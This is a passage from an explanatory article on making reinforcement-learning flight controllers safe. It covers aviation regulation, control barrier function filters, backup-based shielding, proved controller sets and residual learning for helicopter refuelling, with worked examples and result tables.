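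The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The distinction matters for the agents that flew the Cessna Citation and Ren's quadrotor because they changed their policies in flight, so evidence about the policy at take-off might not apply a minute later. The FAA favours introducing AI step by step, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm.

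Manufacturers also need an agreed way to meet such requirements. Since 2019, a joint group from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on a standard for developing machine learning systems for aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025, and its first edition was to cover only supervised learning with networks fixed before flight.

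Mathematical verification may become part of the evidence. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on it in 2023. Collins also supplied a problem for the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, with three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Seven programs settled all 62 checks, proving 45 and finding violations in 17. These networks inform maintenance decisions and do not fly the aircraft, so the programs could check each output without following its effects through a flight.

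## Can a learned controller be made safe by construction?

Proving that a trained network is safe takes a lot of computation, and the proof applies only to that network. Designers can instead build the controller so that its safety does not depend on what the network has learned. The controller can correct the network's unsafe commands before they reach the motors, switch to a backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft, or let the network choose only among controllers already proved safe. Each of these designs comes with a mathematical guarantee that depends on a model of the aircraft.

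### Correcting unsafe commands

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command only if it could lead to a forbidden state. Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α × h ≥ 0

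where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may shrink quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not shrink at all.

Suppose a quadrotor must stay below a ceiling of 3 metres, and the policy commands its climbing speed v directly. If z is the height, then h = 3 − z. Climbing shrinks h at the rate v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α × (3 − z)

With α = 2, the quadrotor may climb at up to 2 m/s at a height of 2 metres, but at no more than 0.2 m/s at 2.9 metres. If the policy commands a climb of 1.5 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 2 metres and cuts it to 0.2 m/s at 2.9 metres. The distance to the ceiling can shrink by at most 86% each second, so it never reaches zero. Control engineers call the region below the ceiling forward invariant, meaning that an aircraft that starts there never leaves.

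On a real quadrotor, the motors set the acceleration a, and the speed changes only afterwards. The usual solution is to treat the speed rule as a second barrier, B = α × (3 − z) − v, and to apply the same inequality to B. This gives

a ≤ α × B − α × v

If the quadrotor is at 2 metres and climbing at 1.5 m/s, B is 0.5 and the limit is 1 − 3 = −2 m/s², so the quadrotor has to slow down, whatever the policy outputs. With several controls, the filter searches for the permitted combination of commands closest to the policy's own.

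Sideways motion takes more steps, because the quadrotor has to rotate and tilt before it moves. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore uses a chain of four barriers. The researchers ran their filter 250 times a second on a real quadrotor's onboard computer. In three indoor flights, obstacles blocked the quadrotor's straight path, and the filter pushed it sideways around them before it continued towards its goal. The flights show that the calculation is fast enough to run on board. But cameras around the room measured the quadrotor's position, the filter had the exact location of every obstacle, and it corrected a conventional controller.

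Researchers have also flown learned policies with filters. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who trained quadrotor policies with a filter already in place. Training with the filter improved the policies' rewards in simulation and on real hardware.

### When the filter needs more than the motors can give

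The inequality guarantees safety only if the aircraft can always carry out some command that satisfies it. In the ceiling example, a designer who wants faster flight might raise α to 10. The inequality then allows the quadrotor to climb at 5 m/s half a metre below the ceiling, but only if it brakes at 50 m/s². An upright quadrotor cannot push itself downwards, so even with its motors off it brakes at only 9.8 m/s², due to gravity. It would rise another 1.28 metres and end up 0.78 metres above the ceiling. A function that ignores the limits of the motors is therefore not a valid CBF, and finding a valid one becomes difficult when the state contains many numbers.

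The filter can also fail if its model of the aircraft is wrong. Kushwaha and Biron studied filters whose models come from flight data. Designers usually give such a filter a safety margin large enough to cover 95% of the model's errors in the recorded flights. When Kushwaha and Biron trained policies on simulated quadrotors, the same margin covered as little as 3% of the model's errors in those policies' flights.

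The recorded flights contained too little variety because an existing policy had flown the quadrotor with only small random changes to its commands. The state determined about 97% of the variation in the commands, so the fitting program could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state that had triggered it. For one simulated quadrotor, the estimated strengths of the four motors were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so the last estimate had the wrong sign. The agent on the Cessna Citation also learned a wrong sign from a short stretch of flight data.

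The margins had to be 5 to 13 times as large to cover the model's errors for the new policies, and the motors could then no longer satisfy the altitude rules reliably. Larger random changes during data collection worked much better. They reduced the errors in motor strength on that quadrotor to between −25% and +12%, and the margin then covered 83% to 98% of the model's errors, even for policies that flew very differently from the recorded one. However, a real aircraft would have to make these larger random movements before it had a reliable filter.

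Kushwaha and Biron then stopped trying to prove safety from the model alone. They freeze the policy and the filter, run them in new simulated episodes, and calculate an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe episode, as one can for a competition agent that has never crashed. The bound holds even if the model is wrong, but only for conditions like those in the test. On six control tasks, their own filtered policies never broke a limit that the filter protected. They also added filters to 120 policies trained by other methods, and 114 passed the test, compared with 78 without a filter.

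The filter did worse on simulated walking and running robots, where it let the robot exceed its speed limit in up to 2.4% of steps. A margin large enough to pass the test eliminated most of the reward. Kushwaha and Biron also audited the first two versions of their study, corrected errors in the test set-up and the learning program, repeated every experiment, and listed the earlier claims that the new results do not support.

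### Switching while the backup can still recover

A program can hand control of the aircraft to a backup controller instead of adjusting a command. Koppejan and Whiteson's agent did this in 2009, but it switched at fixed limits on position and speed, without checking that the backup controller could recover from there. Later designs make this check before every command.

The check described in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) first requires a small region in which the backup can keep the aircraft indefinitely, such as a steady hover well away from any limit. A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the aircraft from there into this region within a set time without breaking a limit.

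The simplest method is model predictive shielding (MPS). Before accepting a command from the learned policy, the program simulates one step with that command, followed by the backup controller. If the simulated aircraft reaches the safe region, the program accepts the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The previous check confirmed that the backup works from the present state, so the program always has a safe option.

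In the ceiling example, suppose a quadrotor at 2 metres is climbing at 4 m/s, and its backup begins by cutting the motors. It would then peak at 2.82 metres, below the ceiling, so the state is recoverable. The policy requests an upward acceleration of 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second. That would bring the quadrotor to 2.43 metres at 4.5 m/s, and even with the motors then cut, it would peak at 3.46 metres, above the ceiling. The program therefore rejects the request and switches to the backup at once.

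This guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If an updraught reduces the braking from 9.8 to 7.8 m/s², the same quadrotor peaks at 3.03 metres, although the program had classified its state as recoverable. Extra weight causes a similar problem near the ground. A quadrotor whose full thrust is twice its weight can stop a descent of 2 m/s in about 20 centimetres, but it needs about 31 centimetres if it is 20% heavier. Designers can add a margin for such errors, but this shrinks the permitted region.

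MPS can also intervene when the learned policy is doing nothing dangerous. Suppose a drone is about to cross the path of another aircraft, and its backup is to brake. If the drone flies on for a tenth of a second and then brakes, it will stop in the other aircraft's way, so MPS makes it brake immediately. But if the drone flies on for a full second, it will be clear of the other aircraft and can brake safely on the far side. A newer method, gatekeeper, searches for such later switching times. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where MPS does, and sometimes in others. However, it has to simulate more possible flights, and it relies on longer-range predictions, which are more likely to be wrong.

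### Learning a better backup

A third way to use a backup controller, the backup control barrier function (CBF), combines it with a filter. The filter changes the policy's command only as much as necessary to keep the aircraft in states from which the backup could recover, and the backup itself may never take control. The policy can fly the aircraft into any of these states, so a poor backup confines the aircraft to a small region.

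*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains the backup by RL. It first chooses a small region around a steady flight condition and proves that a simple linear controller can keep the aircraft there. A neural network then learns to bring the aircraft to this region from elsewhere. The network earns a reward of β^N, where β is slightly below 1, if the aircraft arrives after N steps without breaking a limit, and nothing if it breaks a limit first. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.82 for arriving after 20 steps and 0.55 after 60.

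Before each command, the program simulates flight under this network from the current state and counts the state as recoverable only if the simulated flight reaches the proved region. Nobody has to prove that the network is safe, because a bad network makes the recoverable region smaller but does not make the filter unsafe.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres. The top of the loop was at 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre height limit. The learned backup could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed backup. Near the height limit, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%.

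A larger recoverable region improves tracking because the policy does not have to slow down as early. Half a metre below the ceiling, a quadrotor that can brake only by cutting its motors must not climb faster than 3.1 m/s. This quadrotor's motors can produce up to four times the acceleration of gravity. If it is already upside down, as it would be near the top of a loop, thrust and gravity together can slow it at 49 m/s², so it can climb at up to 7 m/s and still stop in time. A filter whose backup uses this thrust to brake can let the quadrotor follow the loop much more closely.

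The table compares eight methods. The researchers trained each one ten times and flew each resulting policy 1,000 times. The position errors are averages over the middle half of the ten training runs.

| Method | Position error | Flights that stayed below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF with learned backup | 0.59 m | 100% |
| Backup CBF with hand-designed backup | 1.34 m | 100% |
| MPS | 1.99 m | 100% |
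| Filter with a hand-designed CBF | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty for crossing the ceiling | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty for crossing the ceiling | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Penalty adjusted during training (SAC-Lagrangian) | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The filter with the hand-designed CBF did badly partly because it could correct only the thrust. Turning the quadrotor affects its height less directly, so the rotation commands did not appear in the filter's inequality. The large penalty came close to perfect safety, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres, and tracked better than most of the guaranteed methods. It is a strong alternative to them when occasional small violations are acceptable.

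The researchers also tested the finished policy without the filter. It broke the limit in every flight because it had learned to rely on the filter. When they instead trained a policy without the filter and added it afterwards, all flights were safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than for the policy trained with the filter.

However, a filter can interfere with training. If it limits the climb to 0.2 m/s, requests for 0.5, 1 and 3 m/s all produce the same flight and the same reward, so the learner gets no information about which request is better. Kushwaha and Biron found that this stopped learning completely in 4 of 10 runs. A small penalty for each correction solved the problem, because requests that the filter had to change then earned less reward.

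The best method's 10,000 safe flights are weak evidence that it would be safe on a real quadrotor. The filter made its predictions with the same equations that the simulator used to move the aircraft, so the flights tested the program but not whether the model matches a real aircraft. The simulation included no wind or sensor error, and the researchers have not yet flown the method on hardware. They consider it reasonable to assume a known model, because a formal guarantee is generally impossible without knowledge of how the system moves. They list uncertain models and real aircraft as the next steps.

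### Choosing only among proved controllers

The agent in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* chooses only among controllers that the designers have already proved safe, so it can explore at random without a filter. Its task is to fly a simulated quadrotor to a point about 1.1 metres away and hover there.

Fourteen numbers describe the quadrotor's deviation from its planned path: the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration along each of three axes, plus the errors in heading and its rate of change. Each controller multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, called gains. The gains for each axis have three possible settings, as do the gains for the heading, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 controllers.

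An agent that switches between controllers can make the aircraft unstable even if each controller is stable by itself, so proving each one stable isn't enough. For example, controller A might remove any position error but turn a speed error into a position error twice as large, while controller B removes any speed error but turns a position error into a speed error twice as large. Either one removes every error if it acts twice in a row. But if the agent alternates between them, starting with A, a speed error of 1 becomes a position error of 2, then a speed error of 4, then a position error of 8.

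The first version of this work, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), does not prove that switching between controllers is safe, because its proof uses a different measure of error for each one. Even an agent that chose controllers at random stayed safe in 40 simulated flights, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (Zahed, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to keep each controller for a minimum time. If that time is long enough, the errors shrink before the next switch.

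The later study closes the gap by using one measure for all 81 controllers:

V(z) = zᵀPz

Here z is the list of 14 errors, and the matrix P sets how much each error and each combination of errors counts. V is zero when the quadrotor is exactly on its path and grows as it deviates. If Aᵢ describes how the errors change under controller i, the researchers look for a single P that satisfies

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every i

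where Q is a positive definite matrix, which plays the part of a positive number. Apart from the effect of the moving target, V then shrinks under every controller. The target can push V up a little, since the controllers do not fully anticipate its motion. The researchers therefore choose a limit ρ that is high enough for every controller to overcome this push at the edge, and low enough that every state with V ≤ ρ lies within the permitted errors. Switching does not change the state, and so does not change V. A quadrotor that starts with V below ρ stays there, whatever the agent chooses.

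### From the proof to the learned choices

The researchers found such a P for their 81 controllers. The starting errors in the main test were tiny compared with the proved region, as V never exceeded about 0.1% of ρ. So they also ran 700 flights that started closer to the edge, at up to 90% of ρ, and none left the region. These flights used fixed, learned and random choices of controller.

A deep Q-network (DQN) then learned which controller to use by estimating the future reward for each of the 81 choices. It received the 14 errors, its previous choice and the progress along the path, and could choose again every tenth of a second. The reward penalized errors, large control movements and unnecessary switching, but had no term for safety. The researchers trained the network five times, with 60,000 choices each time.

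On 40 new test flights, the learned choices reduced the average hovering error by 17.9%, from 1.33 centimetres with a fixed controller to 1.09. The difference is statistically clear but only 2.4 millimetres. The researchers had picked the fixed controller in advance as the middle one of the 81 and had not tuned it for this flight, so better conventional tuning might achieve some of the same improvement.

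The proof assumes that the model matches the aircraft exactly and that the motors never reach their limits. The researchers tested what happens when the model is wrong, and also trained a second network on 81 controllers with a wider range of gains. Each of those controllers was stable by itself, but the same calculation produced no common P for them. The table shows the share of flights that stayed safe and the share that reached the target on time.

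| Condition | Fixed controller: safe / on time | Learned choice, proved controllers | Learned choice, unproved controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 100% | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100% / 20% | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Sensor delay of 60 milliseconds | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
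| Wrong model, wind, sensor noise and delay | 100% / 10% | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

Controllers with a safety proof held up much better under delay than those without one, although none of either kind stayed safe at a delay of 100 milliseconds. The proof may not explain the difference. The controllers without a proof included some that reacted more strongly, and a controller that reacts strongly to old measurements easily overshoots. The researchers say that these results do not extend the safety guarantee to delays or a wrong model.

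The safety limits in these tests were also loose. The quadrotor could drift 6 metres sideways, tilt by 60 degrees and sink to 15 centimetres above the ground. In a 3 m/s wind it stayed within those limits, but no policy reached the target on time. When its mass and motor strength differed from the model's, the quadrotor also hovered less accurately with the learned choices of controller than with the fixed controller, with an error of 5.0 centimetres against 3.9. The network had learned which controllers suited the model, and some of those choices were presumably wrong for a different aircraft.

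The researchers acknowledge that requiring one measure for all controllers is strict and may exclude combinations that are actually safe. They accept this so that the agent can switch controllers at any moment. The agent also can't invent a manoeuvre that none of the 81 controllers would fly. A quadrotor with this design could not learn the loop in the ceiling test unless its designers first proved a set of controllers for it.

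### Letting the network correct a conventional controller

Learning can also play a smaller part, as it did on NASA's F-15B, where a network only corrected a conventional controller.

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* describes a version that uses RL. The conventional controller uses a model of the aircraft to set the rudder, elevator and ailerons. The policy influences these control surfaces only by adjusting 12 estimates of the model's errors, which the conventional controller then compensates for. Each of the three axes has four estimates, one for a constant push and three for errors in the effects of the control surfaces. A fixed rule keeps all 12 within set bounds, which limits the damage a bad policy can do.

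A CBF filter limits the aircraft's bank and pitch to 30 degrees. It would normally need a margin for the largest possible disturbance, but a separate program, the disturbance observer, continuously estimates the disturbance, so the margin only has to cover the error in that estimate. After a short time, this error is at most

fastest change in the disturbance / observer gain

For example, if the unexplained angular acceleration can change by at most 1 rad/s² per second and the gain is 10, the error settles below 0.1 rad/s², while the unexplained acceleration itself might be 20 times as large.

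The policy and the filter can work against each other. When the filter stops the aircraft from banking further, the aircraft no longer moves as the conventional controller commanded. The policy would treat this as another model error and push harder against the filter. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the effect of the filter's correction from the expected motion, a technique called hedging. In a simulated flight without hedging, the policy's estimates grew until they reached their bounds. With hedging, the policy did not respond to the filter's corrections, and the aircraft followed its commands closely whenever they were within the limits.

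The filter's guarantee depends on known bounds on the disturbance's size and rate of change. It also requires that the control surfaces can cancel the disturbance, which may not be true if one jams. The learned corrections have no guarantee of their own. The evidence so far comes from one representative scenario in simulation, where the conventional controller alone followed its pitch commands poorly and exceeded the bank limit.

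### Refuelling a helicopter in the air

To refuel in flight, a helicopter has to push a probe into a drogue, a small basket at the end of a hose behind a tanker aircraft. The drogue moves in the disturbed air, and the approaching helicopter pushes it aside. *Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling* (Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra, 2023) applies residual learning to this task by adding a learned correction to a conventional controller.

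The corrections change the commanded roll, pitch, vertical speed and turning rate, and each has a fixed maximum. The program combines them with the conventional commands as

command = β × learned correction + (1 − β) × conventional command

β is 0.1 far from the drogue and is meant to rise to 0.9 near it, because the conventional controller's model is least reliable there. With the constants printed in the paper, the rise wouldn't happen until the probe was 2.7 metres past the drogue, so one of them probably has the wrong sign. The researchers proved the conventional controller stable without the learned part. They argue that the limits on the learned corrections keep the helicopter stable, but those limits don't show that the conventional controller remains stable when the program scales its commands down to 10%.

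The researchers trained the policy on a simplified helicopter that adopts any commanded tilt instantly, then flew it without further training in a detailed simulation of a Black Hawk. They also trained a second version under a safety constraint that the helicopter must not overshoot the drogue. This version earns an extra reward λ for every safe step, and the program raises λ whenever the policy is safe too rarely. In theory, this gives the helicopter a 99% probability of staying within the constraint for the whole manoeuvre.

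| Controller | Average docking error | Largest error in 100 dockings |
|---|---|---|
| Learned correction, simplified helicopter | 0.015 m | 0.032 m |
| Learned correction with safety constraint, simplified helicopter | 0.071 m | 0.080 m |
| Conventional controller alone | 0.324 m | 0.551 m |
| Learned correction, detailed helicopter | 0.246 m | 1.334 m |
| Learned correction with safety constraint, detailed helicopter | 0.307 m | 1.140 m |

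On the simplified helicopter, the policy met the safety constraint and docked within the required 10 centimetres. On the detailed one, the average error was 24% smaller than with the conventional controller alone, but the largest error was more than twice as big. In a manoeuvre where the helicopter could hit the hose or drogue, the rare large miss may matter more than the better average. The safety constraint reduced the largest error only slightly and removed most of the improvement in the average.

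The helicopter also overshot the drogue in the detailed simulation, violating a constraint it had met in training. Jayarathne and colleagues explain that the policy was not trained on the detailed helicopter's more complex responses. They suggest training on randomly varied models and then retraining on the detailed one. This might well reduce the errors, but the 99% figure would still apply only to simulated helicopters.
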